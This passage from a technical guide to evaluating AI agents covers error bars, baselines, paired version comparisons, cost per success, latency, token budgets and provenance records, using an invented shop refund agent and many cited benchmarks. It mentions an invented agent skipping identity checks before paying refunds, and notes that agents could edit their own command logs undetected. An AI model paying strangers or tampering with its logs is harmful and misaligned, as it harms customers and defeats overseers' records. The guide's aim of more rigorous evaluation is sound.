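More runs would only slightly reduce the error bar for tasks of this kind, shown in the last line of the table. Unlimited runs would shrink it from 5.6 to about 5.1 points, while doubling the number of tasks would shrink it to about 4. The shop should therefore write new tasks before paying for a sixth run.

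The extra runs are more useful for finding rare, serious failures. In the first run, B paid before checking the customer's identity on four tasks. Across all five runs, it did so on eleven tasks, and on most of those it followed the correct order at least once. An engineer who reran one of these tasks to confirm a fix could easily see it pass even though the fault was still there.

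## Better than what?

An average of 83% over five runs doesn't tell the shop whether version B is any good. That depends on what else could handle the refunds. A baseline is a system or result that a harness reports next to a new one for comparison. These are invented results for four baselines on the shop's 100 tasks, to compare with the 84 that B passed in its first run:

| Baseline | Tasks passed | What the comparison is for |
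|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | 6 | Finding tasks that anything can pass |
| Short script with fixed rules and stock replies | 52 | Deciding whether the job needs a language model |
| Version A, now in use | 80 | Deciding whether to replace it |
| The shop's own clerks | 93 | Seeing how much room for improvement is left |

### Scoring well by doing nothing

In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that quits immediately also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the benchmark's original paper, *τ-bench* (2024), GPT-4o passed 35.2% of the airline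 tasks, fewer than the agent that does nothing. The idle agent also gets the same result on every attempt, so its pass^k is 38% for any k.

GPT-4o was still far more useful than an idle program because it could complete some of the tasks that required a change, but the pass rate didn't separate those tasks from the rest. A harness can run a do-nothing agent once, at almost no cost, and list the tasks it passes. Each of those tasks needs another assertion, such as a check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it couldn't give a refund.

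*CogArena* (2026), which tests agents with behavioural experiments, used a script that presses random valid keys as a baseline. An audit found four checks that random responses passed too easily, and the benchmark's developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. Over 100 sessions with the revised checks, the script still averaged 31.3 on the composite score, partly because it always finished the experiment and got full marks for completion. Without that baseline, a reader might take a score of 35 as a sign of some ability.

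Random actions are a neutral baseline only in some environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that an agent acting at random in Minecraft would barely affect its surroundings, but could do great damage in other environments. A refund agent that called its tools at random might pay strangers, so the do-nothing agent is a better baseline for the shop.

Some benchmarks build the trivial baseline into the score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), in which agents have to label large sets of data on a limited budget, replaces missing answers with uninformative ones and reports

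relative gain = (score − trivial baseline) / (ceiling − trivial baseline)

A harness can rescale scores so that the trivial baseline is 0 and the ceiling is 1. With a baseline of 38% and a ceiling of 100%, a score of 69% becomes 0.5, and GPT-4o's 35.2% becomes slightly negative. Rescaling works well when the baseline comes from guessing. When it comes from a faulty grader, as on τ-bench, fixing the grader is better, because two agents with the same rescaled score may have passed very different tasks.

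### A simpler system

A comparison with a simpler system can show that an agent isn't worth building, even before anyone considers its cost. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite two examples from 2026, both about tuning machine-learning models, which classical search algorithms can do without a language model. In one, by Ferreira and colleagues, an agent came closer to the classical algorithms when it could edit the training code, but it still performed worse. In the other, Rodrigues and colleagues found that a language model's advice added nothing measurable once the classical search started from the same default settings. If the search had started from worse settings, the advice might have looked valuable.

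The shop should therefore put some effort into its script. If an engineer could raise the script's score from 52 to 75 in an afternoon, the case for a language model would be much weaker.

### People given the same tasks

People rarely score 100% on benchmarks. On *LiveAgentBench* (2026), a set of everyday tasks, people completed about 69% and agents about 24%. The agents' score is out of date, but the human score is still useful because it shows that 100% isn't a realistic target for a person. The 31% of tasks that people didn't complete may include faulty tasks as well as hard ones.

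METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them with people by measuring the length of a task as the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

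METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where the human times come from for the tasks METR used before the November report. For most tasks, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish as quickly as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours would give a time of two hours. Where it had no reliable times, it used experts' estimates or times from quality checks. For each model, it fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and found the human time at which that chance is 50%.

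This method is weakest on long tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the November report added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Cotra, who works at METR, had already noted in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that human times for long tasks were more often guesses than measurements. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

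The human times could be wrong in either direction. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the contractors knew less about each task than someone who does similar work daily. But leaving out failed attempts probably makes the times too short, since the people who gave up might have needed the longest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

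A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

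Results on checkable tasks also don't carry over to tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The shop's own clerks are the right people to test, since they know its policy and customers. They should have the same tools and deal with the same simulated customer as the agents. The clerks' pass rate should include the tasks they fail. Any task that every clerk fails is probably faulty.

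### Twelve fixes and eight regressions

The release decision depends mostly on how B compares with A, and the harness should make that comparison task by task. In the invented example, the first runs of the two versions give:

| | B passed | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A passed | 72 | 8 |
| A failed | 12 | 8 |

B fixed 12 tasks and broke 8, for a net gain of 4. With N tasks, b fixes and c regressions,

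standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

which is √(20 − 0.16)/100, or 4.5 percentage points. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the runs as two separate sets of 100 tasks, it would get √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100), or 5.4 points. Some tasks are hard for both versions, and comparing each task with itself removes that shared difficulty. An unpaired comparison would need about 148 tasks per version to be as precise. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also recommends comparing outcomes item by item.

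Pairing doesn't always give a smaller error. If B had fixed 4 tasks and broken none, the standard error would be 2.0 points. If it had fixed 20 and broken 16, the standard error would be 6.0, and the unpaired estimate of 5.4 would be too small. The pass rates are 80% and 84% in both cases, so readers also need the numbers of fixes and regressions to work out the correct error.

Only the 20 tasks on which the two versions got different results help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to be a fix as a regression, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time (p ≈ 0.50). This is the exact form of McNemar's test. A split of 15 to 5 would have given p ≈ 0.04. The 12 to 8 split doesn't show that the versions are equal either, because the 95% interval for B's gain runs from about −5 to +13 points.

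The list of the eight regressions may matter more to the decision than the gain. Customers already rely on what A does correctly, and a new fault can be much more serious than the faults B fixes. But some of the eight may be due to chance. B's results vary from run to run on 25 tasks, and comparing pairs of its five runs gives an average of 7.5 apparent regressions, even though B did not change.

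The team therefore checks how B did on those eight tasks in its four later runs. It leaves out the first run because it picked the tasks based on B's failures in that run.

| B's failure in the first run | Tasks | Failed all 4 later runs | Passed 3 of 4 later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid before the identity check | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Left the database in the wrong state | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Grader rejected a valid solution | 1 | 1 | 0 |
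| Test environment crashed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B almost certainly can't do two of the tasks that A passed. B's three early payments are less consistent failures but more serious ones, and A checked the customer's identity before paying on all three tasks. But A has been run only once, so it may also pay early sometimes. The team should run A four more times and count its early payments before it calls B's a new fault. Every count in a report needs a baseline like this, because four early payments by B would look quite different if A made six.

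### How many runs does a comparison need?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives a formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

n = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Δ is the gain the team wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs of the same version. z₁ and z₂ set how often the comparison may be wrong. With z₁ = 1.96, two equal versions will appear to differ 5% of the time. With z₂ = 0.84, the team will detect a real gain of size Δ 80% of the time.

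In the study's median case, σ was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)² runs of each version, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

These numbers don't apply to other suites, because σ depends on the agent and the tasks. Even within the study, σ ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so detecting a 2-point gain would take between 2 and 13 runs. σ also depends on the number of tasks. The study's benchmark has 500, and with 100 of the same kind, σ would be √5 times as large and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 45 runs instead of 9. For the shop, B's results imply a σ of about 2.7 points. If A has the same σ, the shop needs 8 runs of each version to detect a 4-point gain and about 30 to detect a 2-point gain. For the single task of predicting late flights, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated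 that they would need 39 to 113 runs of each pairing to tell the agents apart.

The formula assumes that the team already knows σ. Two or three runs give a very poor estimate of σ, so the smallest run counts the formula gives are too low. The formula also doesn't account for the choice of tasks, so eight runs of each version couldn't show that B would be better on other refund requests.

Large gains can be detected with far less testing. Anthropic suggests that a new team start with 20–50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have effects large enough to show up in a small suite.

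### Trying many versions

Suppose the team had written ten versions of the agent, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and run each one once. If their scores varied as much as B's, the highest score would average about 84%. B's first score would then be what we'd expect from luck alone, so a report should state how many versions the team tried before choosing one.

One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of versions compared with the baseline. With five candidates, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.01. In the median case of *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, detecting a 2-point gain then takes 14 runs instead of 9. Often a simpler remedy is to pick the best-scoring version from one set of runs, then run it and the baseline again and report only the new results.

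New tasks are even better for that second comparison, because repeated selection favours versions that happen to suit the old tasks. In the flight study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, each agent could test up to 40 changes to its program against flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, the finished programs kept a third of their gain over the starting program. Part of that loss may come from differences between the two years.

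### Finding limits and catching regressions

Anthropic recommends capability suites, which show what an agent can do, alongside regression suites, which contain tasks the agent already handles. A capability suite should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement. Once an agent passes nearly all of its tasks, they can move to the regression suite. Descript, a video-editing company, regularly runs a separate suite for each purpose.

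A capability suite becomes misleading as scores approach 100%, because only the hardest tasks remain unsolved and a large improvement barely raises the score. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model a single attempt at short problems and missed its gains on longer ones, so the company built a new set of tests for agents.

On a capability suite, the average gain and its error matter most, and a few lost tasks may be acceptable. On a regression suite, someone should look into every failure, though some will be false alarms. If an agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, at least one task will fail in 63% of runs. The harness can rerun a failed task several times before it blocks a release, unless the failure was something the agent must never do.

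The shop currently uses its 100 tasks for both purposes, and they serve neither very well. The 68 tasks that B passed in all five runs are candidates for a regression suite, but five passes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task would pass it five times in a row 59% of the time. The tasks that B sometimes or always fails can form the capability suite, once the team has fixed the grader. The three tasks on which B occasionally paid too early belong in the regression suite anyway, because the shop can't accept even an occasional payment to a stranger.

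## What did the result cost, and how long did it take?

The comparison of versions A and B has so far left out cost and time. In the invented example, a trial costs $0.40 with A and $0.90 with B, and customers also wait longer with B. Readers need these figures to judge whether B's lead of four tasks is worth the extra money and waiting. A harness can collect them with little extra work, because model providers usually return token counts with every response.

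### What to record for each trial

Providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. Input tokens are everything the model reads. For an agent, that usually includes the whole conversation so far, which the scaffold sends again at every step. If the provider has recently processed the same text, it can reuse that work and charge less for those "cached" tokens. Reasoning tokens are the ones a model writes before its visible answer, and providers typically bill them as output even if the user never sees them. With invented prices, a typical trial of version B looks like this:

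| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 60,000 | $5.00 | $0.30 |
| Cached input | 400,000 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Reasoning | 12,000 | $25.00 | $0.30 |
| Visible output | 4,000 | $25.00 | $0.10 |
| Total | 476,000 | | $0.90 |

A harness that priced all the input at the full rate would report $2.70, three times the true cost. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge an error of this kind in their leaderboard, HAL, where the costs for one coding scaffold ignore its cached tokens. *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, gives both the observed cost for the model GLM 5.2 and a cost that assumes it reused cached text as often as the other models did.

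The harness should also store the number of tool calls and retries, any tool fees, the elapsed time, and the dated price list. It should list the cost of the judge and the simulated customer separately, because the shop won't pay for either once real customers arrive. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare tasks, leaves judge calls, infrastructure and discarded attempts out of its costs and says so next to the figures.

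Reports should give both token counts and dollar costs. Dollar figures go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues used prices from 24 September 2025 and noted that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. A team that has stored the token counts can recalculate the cost at current prices. But token counts alone don't show which system is cheaper. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per trial as Claude Opus 4.6 and cost a ninth as much.

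List prices alone are also a poor guide to cost, because models differ in how much text they generate. Moon's *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which list prices ranked models incorrectly by actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons.

### The price of a success

An average cost per trial makes an agent that fails cheaply look good. Cost per success corrects this by including the money spent on failures:

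cost per success = total cost of all trials / number of successes

A's 100 trials cost $40 and produced 80 successes, or $0.50 per success. B's cost $90 and produced 84, or $1.07 per success. But the shop already has A, so it needs to know what the extra successes cost. B costs $50 more per 100 requests and handles four more correctly, so each additional success costs $12.50.

The gap between the average cost of a success and the cost of an additional one can be just as large in real results. In *HealthAgentBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 38 times in 75 for $136.15, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 43 times for $353.89. The average cost per success was $3.58 for Sonnet and $8.23 for Opus, but Opus's five additional successes cost about $44 each.

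B is worth its price if avoiding one failure saves the shop more than $12.50. If a clerk can fix any failure for $5, the total cost per request is $1.40 for A and $1.70 for B. But a payment to a thief costs far more than $5, so the shop should count the cost of B's early payments separately.

The figure of $12.50 is also very uncertain, because it comes from dividing by a small difference. The 95% interval for B's gain ran from about −5 to +13 points. An additional success would cost $3.85 if the gain were 13 points and $50 if it were 1 point. If the gain were zero or negative, the shop would pay more and get no additional successes. A report should give the interval for the gain next to any cost per additional success.

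*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the same measure for a single problem, as the expected cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. The measure is infinite for a problem that the model never solves. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, a success takes 1/R attempts on average, so the measure is the expected cost of getting one. This assumes that the user can recognize a failure and try again, but a shop often learns of a failed refund from a customer's complaint.

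For jobs that need reliability, a harness can divide the total cost by the number of tasks that passed in every trial. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) did this for 18 models that attempted each simulated business task 20 times. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, about $0.13, but ranked third by cost per task passed all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. The cost per task passed all 20 times includes the cost of all 20 trials, so it is useful for ranking models but doesn't predict what one job will cost.

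### The accuracy–cost frontier

With several systems to compare, a team can first discard any that another system beats on both accuracy and cost. The rest form the Pareto frontier. Suppose a clerk costs the shop $5 per request and the script costs almost nothing:

| System | Cost per request | Passed | Cost per success | Cost per additional success over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | $0.00 | 52 | $0.00 | – |
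| Version A | $0.40 | 80 | $0.50 | $1.43 |
| Version B | $0.90 | 84 | $1.07 | $12.50 |
| Clerks | $5.00 | 93 | $5.38 | $45.56 |

All four are on the frontier. A version that passed 82 tasks for $1.00 each would not be, because B is cheaper and passes more. The frontier only removes bad choices, so the shop still has to decide how much a success is worth.

Many of the systems that Kapoor and colleagues tested on HAL in 2025 were bad choices in this sense. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only 1 of 9 benchmarks, and on the average benchmark less than a third of the models were. In a test of web navigation, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577, about nine times as much as GPT-5 in another ($171), and its accuracy was two percentage points lower. The leaderboard's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, lists two agents that scored 9.2% on SciCode, one for $111.11 and the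 other for $1.74.

Most HAL results come from single runs because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. Luck may therefore determine which of two close systems is on the frontier, but it is much less likely to explain a ninefold difference in cost. Princeton has also stopped adding new models while it works on reliability, so HAL doesn't show whether the pattern holds for newer ones.

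Newer results are mixed. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long computer tasks published in July, the most accurate model cost about $11 per task, and the costliest, at about $26, had a much lower pass rate. On *BixBench3*, average costs ranged from $0.35 to $129.14 per task, and again the best score didn't come from the costliest model. But Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an expanded version published in October, found that the best of 15 models was also by far the most expensive. These four models were on the frontier:

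| Model | Cost per task | Solved, of 77 | Cost per additional task solved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | $3.71 | 15 | – |
| Kimi K3 | $32.09 | 17 | about $1,090 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $67.60 | 32 | about $180 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $397.16 | 37 | about $5,100 |

(A task counts as solved here if the agent earned at least 95% of the available credit. The last column follows from the other two.)

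Kimi K3 is on the frontier only because no single model beats it. A user who sent a random 44% of tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to hy4 would pay the same as for Kimi K3 and could expect to solve 22 or 23 tasks instead of 17. HAL's frontier allows for such mixtures, and a harness that does the same will rule out more poor choices.

Li and colleagues applied no discount for cached tokens, so their dollar figures are too high, especially for long runs that resend a lot of text. For each model, between 83% and 99% of the cost came from tasks it never solved. Tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved cost an average of $101 each, while those it didn't solve cost an average of $664, so an agent that stopped earlier on hopeless tasks could cost much less to run, even if it solved no more of them.

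Cost and accuracy don't measure harm. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of office agents, lists each model's rate of harmful side effects, such as emails to the wrong person, next to its completion rate and cost. The shop needs the side-effect rate too, because an agent that skips identity checks will use fewer tokens and so cost less.

### Paying for more reasoning

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 21 of them the higher setting did not improve accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced accuracy, but the count includes ties. This is weak evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, because with single runs one would expect a result near half if the extra reasoning made little difference.

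*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with eight newer models on four benchmarks. Higher effort often, but not always, increased the total number of tasks solved. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance could explain losses of this size.

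The evidence on cost is stronger. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so extra effort couldn't have improved the result. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, the cost of such a task with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, partly because the agent took about twice as many steps and re-sent its history at each one. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 model calls instead of 5.4.

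Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and raising it only when an answer fails a correctness check. This did at least as well as always using the highest effort, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. But it needs a reliable check, which the shop doesn't have for live refunds.

### Where the time goes

A harness should record at least three durations for each trial. Time to first output runs from the customer's message to the agent's first word, and affects whether the customer thinks the chat is working. Time to completion runs until the agent finishes the task. Time spent waiting on tools helps an engineer decide whether to speed up the database or use a faster model. The harness should exclude the simulated customer's typing time from all three.

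For current agents, the model is often the slow part. Li and colleagues found that agents spent 48–76% of each run waiting for the model to respond. The average step took 23 seconds with MiniMax M3 and 141 seconds with Hunyuan hy4. Hy4 took fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks it solved (medians of 58 and 68), so a report that gave only elapsed time would have made an efficient agent on slow servers look like one that took unnecessary steps.

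The mean is a poor summary of waiting times because a few very slow trials can raise it while most customers notice nothing. The median gives the typical wait, and the 95th percentile gives the time that only one customer in twenty exceeds. The mean can be misleading for cost too. In Moon's tests on competition mathematics, half of the calls to Claude Fable 5 cost less than about $0.10, but the most expensive cost $1.99 and the mean was $0.22.

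High percentiles need enough data. Moon reports a 95th percentile only for tests with at least 20 different questions, and a 99th percentile only for tests with at least 100. Repeated runs of the same question don't count towards these minimums. The shop's 100 tasks would just meet the minimum for a 99th percentile, but the result would depend almost entirely on the one or two slowest tasks. Trials that hit the time limit have to stay in the calculation, because leaving them out removes the slowest cases.

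Times from a test run can also be misleading because harnesses run many trials at once. Kapoor and colleagues ran HAL on hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut testing time from weeks to hours. They concede that rate limits, server load and machine startup time distort their latency figures, and they plan to add small samples run one at a time. The best sample for the shop would have about as many simultaneous conversations as the shop expects on a normal day, and a second sample would have as many as it expects in its busiest hour.

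### Wasted steps

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) studied why agents that operate a computer through its screen are so slow. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate should take a person under 30 seconds. They timed two agents on 39 tasks. Calls to large models for planning and checking took 87% of the time in one agent and 97% in the other, while clicking and typing took under 2% in both. Later steps were slower because each prompt included the history of all previous steps.

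They then worked out the fewest steps that a person would need for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a standard benchmark for such agents. Their efficiency score is

(average over tasks of success × human steps / agent steps) × (1 − average steps in failed tasks / step limit)

where success is 1 or 0. The best of 16 agents succeeded on 41.4% of tasks but had an efficiency score of only 15.6%, or 9.6% if several actions on the same screen counted as one step. Dividing the success rate by these scores gives 2.7 and 4.3, and the paper concludes that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

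That conclusion is too strong, because the second half of the formula penalizes steps in failed tasks. If the agent's failures used half of the step limit on average, this penalty would halve its score. Without the penalty, the 2.7 would fall to about 1.3, meaning the agent's successful runs were only about a third longer than necessary. A harness should report wasted steps in successful runs separately from steps spent on failed runs, because engineers would fix them in different ways.

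Some of the failures wasted a lot of time and money. One agent had to make Bing the default search engine. Its planning model correctly chose to click on a list in the settings, but the smaller model that chose where to click kept selecting the browser's tabs. The agent repeated this for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. These were 2025 agents and newer ones may get stuck less often, but a harness can still catch such loops with a simple check that flags trials repeating nearly the same action on an unchanged screen.

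### A score holds only for its budget

Every harness stops agents at some limit on tokens, time or money, and a different limit can give a different score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models far more tokens than usual:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
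|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate progress.

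The budget can also change a ranking. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four models between 64 and 4,096 tokens per answer, and their ranking changed with the limit on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues allowed three hours per task. With a one-hour limit, Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. They estimate, again ignoring caching, that a solution found in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one found in the first.

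An agent that runs out of budget might still fail with a larger one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly reached its token limit on a set of hacking exercises. Raising the limit substantially barely improved its success rate, so it was probably using tokens unproductively.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores at different budgets. This takes no extra runs if the harness stores how many tokens or seconds each trial had used when it passed. The score at any smaller budget is the share of trials that passed within that budget. The method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit, which may be false if the scaffold shows the agent its remaining budget.

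In the invented example, the shop timed its first runs of A and B one trial at a time:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first output, median | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Time to completion, median | 50 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Time to completion, 95th percentile | 140 seconds | 290 seconds |
| Waiting on tools, median | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Passed with no time limit that mattered | 80 | 84 |
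| Passed within three minutes | 78 | 75 |

If customers tend to give up after three minutes, B goes from four tasks ahead to three behind. That deficit could also be luck, but the shop would pay more than twice as much per request for a version that may be no better for its customers. Faster tools would hardly help, since B spends most of its time waiting for the model. The team could try a lower effort setting, which might make B faster and cheaper, but they would then have to rerun all the tests.

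## What exactly produced the number?

If the shop's team reruns version B at a lower effort setting, it will have two sets of results under the same name. Someone who finds a score of 84 in a spreadsheet months later won't know which setting it came from. A harness can prevent this by storing a provenance record with every result, listing everything that could have affected it. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for making evaluations reproducible are only beginning to emerge. This is an invented record for B's first run:

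| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Version B, run 1 of 5, 12 November 2026, final test |
| Model | shopmodel-large-2026-10-02, through its developer's own interface |
| Settings | High effort; at most 32,000 output tokens per call; temperature fixed by the provider |
| Scaffold | Code version 7c1e90d; system prompt version 14 |
| Tools | Order lookup, identity check, policy search, payment, messaging |
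| Stopping rule | 20 customer messages, 2 million tokens or 15 minutes |
| Task set | Refunds 1.0.0, all 100 tasks |
| Grader | Version 1.0.0, with the judge's model and rubric version |
| Simulated customer | Model identifier and prompt version |
| Environment image | sha256:9b42…e07c |
| Machine | 2 processors; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, 12 GB limit; one trial at a time |
| Network | Closed, except to the model providers |
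| Unknown | The provider's hardware and server load |

The harness should fill in these fields itself. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, each agent's report includes the paper's identifier, and the harness overwrites this with the identifier it assigned. But the agent can still edit the stored log of its own commands, and nothing in the harness would detect the change. Logs are safer if they are kept where the agent can't write.

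The last row is there because readers may assume a default when a field is blank, and defaults vary. Epoch AI, a research group, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found three different default temperatures: 0, 0.5 and 1. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for evaluation results that marks unknown settings as missing.

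### The model and its settings

The record should include the model's exact identifier because developers often sell several versions under similar names. It should also include the date of the evaluation because a provider can change a hosted model without renaming it.

Many companies host open models, and they don't all get the same results from them. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and the scores differed for every model. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut them off early. One host of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss never received the right effort setting from the service that forwarded the requests, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. A record of the requested setting would have been wrong. (Epoch AI counted persistent errors as wrong answers in this test, which made unreliable hosts look worse than they would with more retries.)

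Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests trying a few questions first and investigating if the results are far from published scores.

Leaving out the temperature setting matters more for some tests than for others. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance because the test had so few questions. But DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower on programming tasks at temperature 0, and a reader can't know in advance how much the setting matters for a given test.

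The tool list can also change a score in unexpected ways. Zhou and colleagues removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from an agent that attempted each of 30 mathematics problems four times. Its correct answers rose from 104 to 116 out of 120, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 30 to 29.

Unless a report states the stopping rule, readers can't tell whether an agent failed at the task or hit a limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task, and leading models rarely need all of it. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes exceeded its output token limit, and the team had not turned on a setting that allows up to 128,000 output tokens. Readers need to know this to compare that score with another.

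### Tasks and graders

A benchmark's tasks can change while its name stays the same. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 faulty tasks in version 2.1, released in May, and the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%. A run can also leave out tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of problems with the test environments.

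Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that people know what to do with old results. If the first number changes, the agent faces something new, such as different instructions or more memory, and old trials need rerunning. If only the second changes, the grader is different and the stored trials need regrading. If only the third changes, the update affects things like documentation, and old results remain valid.

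Evaluators can regrade a run only if the harness has kept the agent's output. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, kept every agent's report and logs and regraded all of them with one version of its grader. On all 109 tasks, that version gave a reference solution a score of 1 and an agent that did nothing a score of 0.

If the grader changes and nobody regrades the old results, they should be kept separate from new ones, as in *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software for deployment. Mixing them is a long-standing danger. Batzner and colleagues recall that the model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, because two evaluation harnesses ran the exam differently.

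### Why a tag isn't enough

An agent usually works inside a container, an isolated environment that the harness starts from a stored image. The image holds the operating system, programs and files the agent will find there. For the shop, it includes the copy of the order database.

People usually refer to an image by a name and a tag, such as "refund-env:latest", but the tag's owner can move it to another image at any time. If an engineer updates the database software and reuses the tag, runs before and after the update will have used different environments, though their records all list "refund-env:latest". Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers, and its *Images* documentation warns against using "latest" for live services because it makes it hard to track which version is running.

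A digest is the 64-character result of running an image's content through a hash function called SHA-256. The same content always gives the same digest, and changing even one byte gives a completely different one. Nobody can move a digest to another image, and anyone who downloads the image can recalculate the digest to confirm that they have the right image. Docker's *Image digests* explains that one tag can cover several images for different kinds of processor, each with its own digest. The harness should record the digest of the image it actually ran.

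A digest identifies a container image but doesn't preserve it, so whoever runs the evaluation has to keep a copy. Keeping only the build recipe may not be enough. *WingBench* (2026), in which agents try to design better aircraft wings, publishes a recipe that starts from a base image with a fixed digest, but building from it doesn't recreate the exact image used in the original runs.

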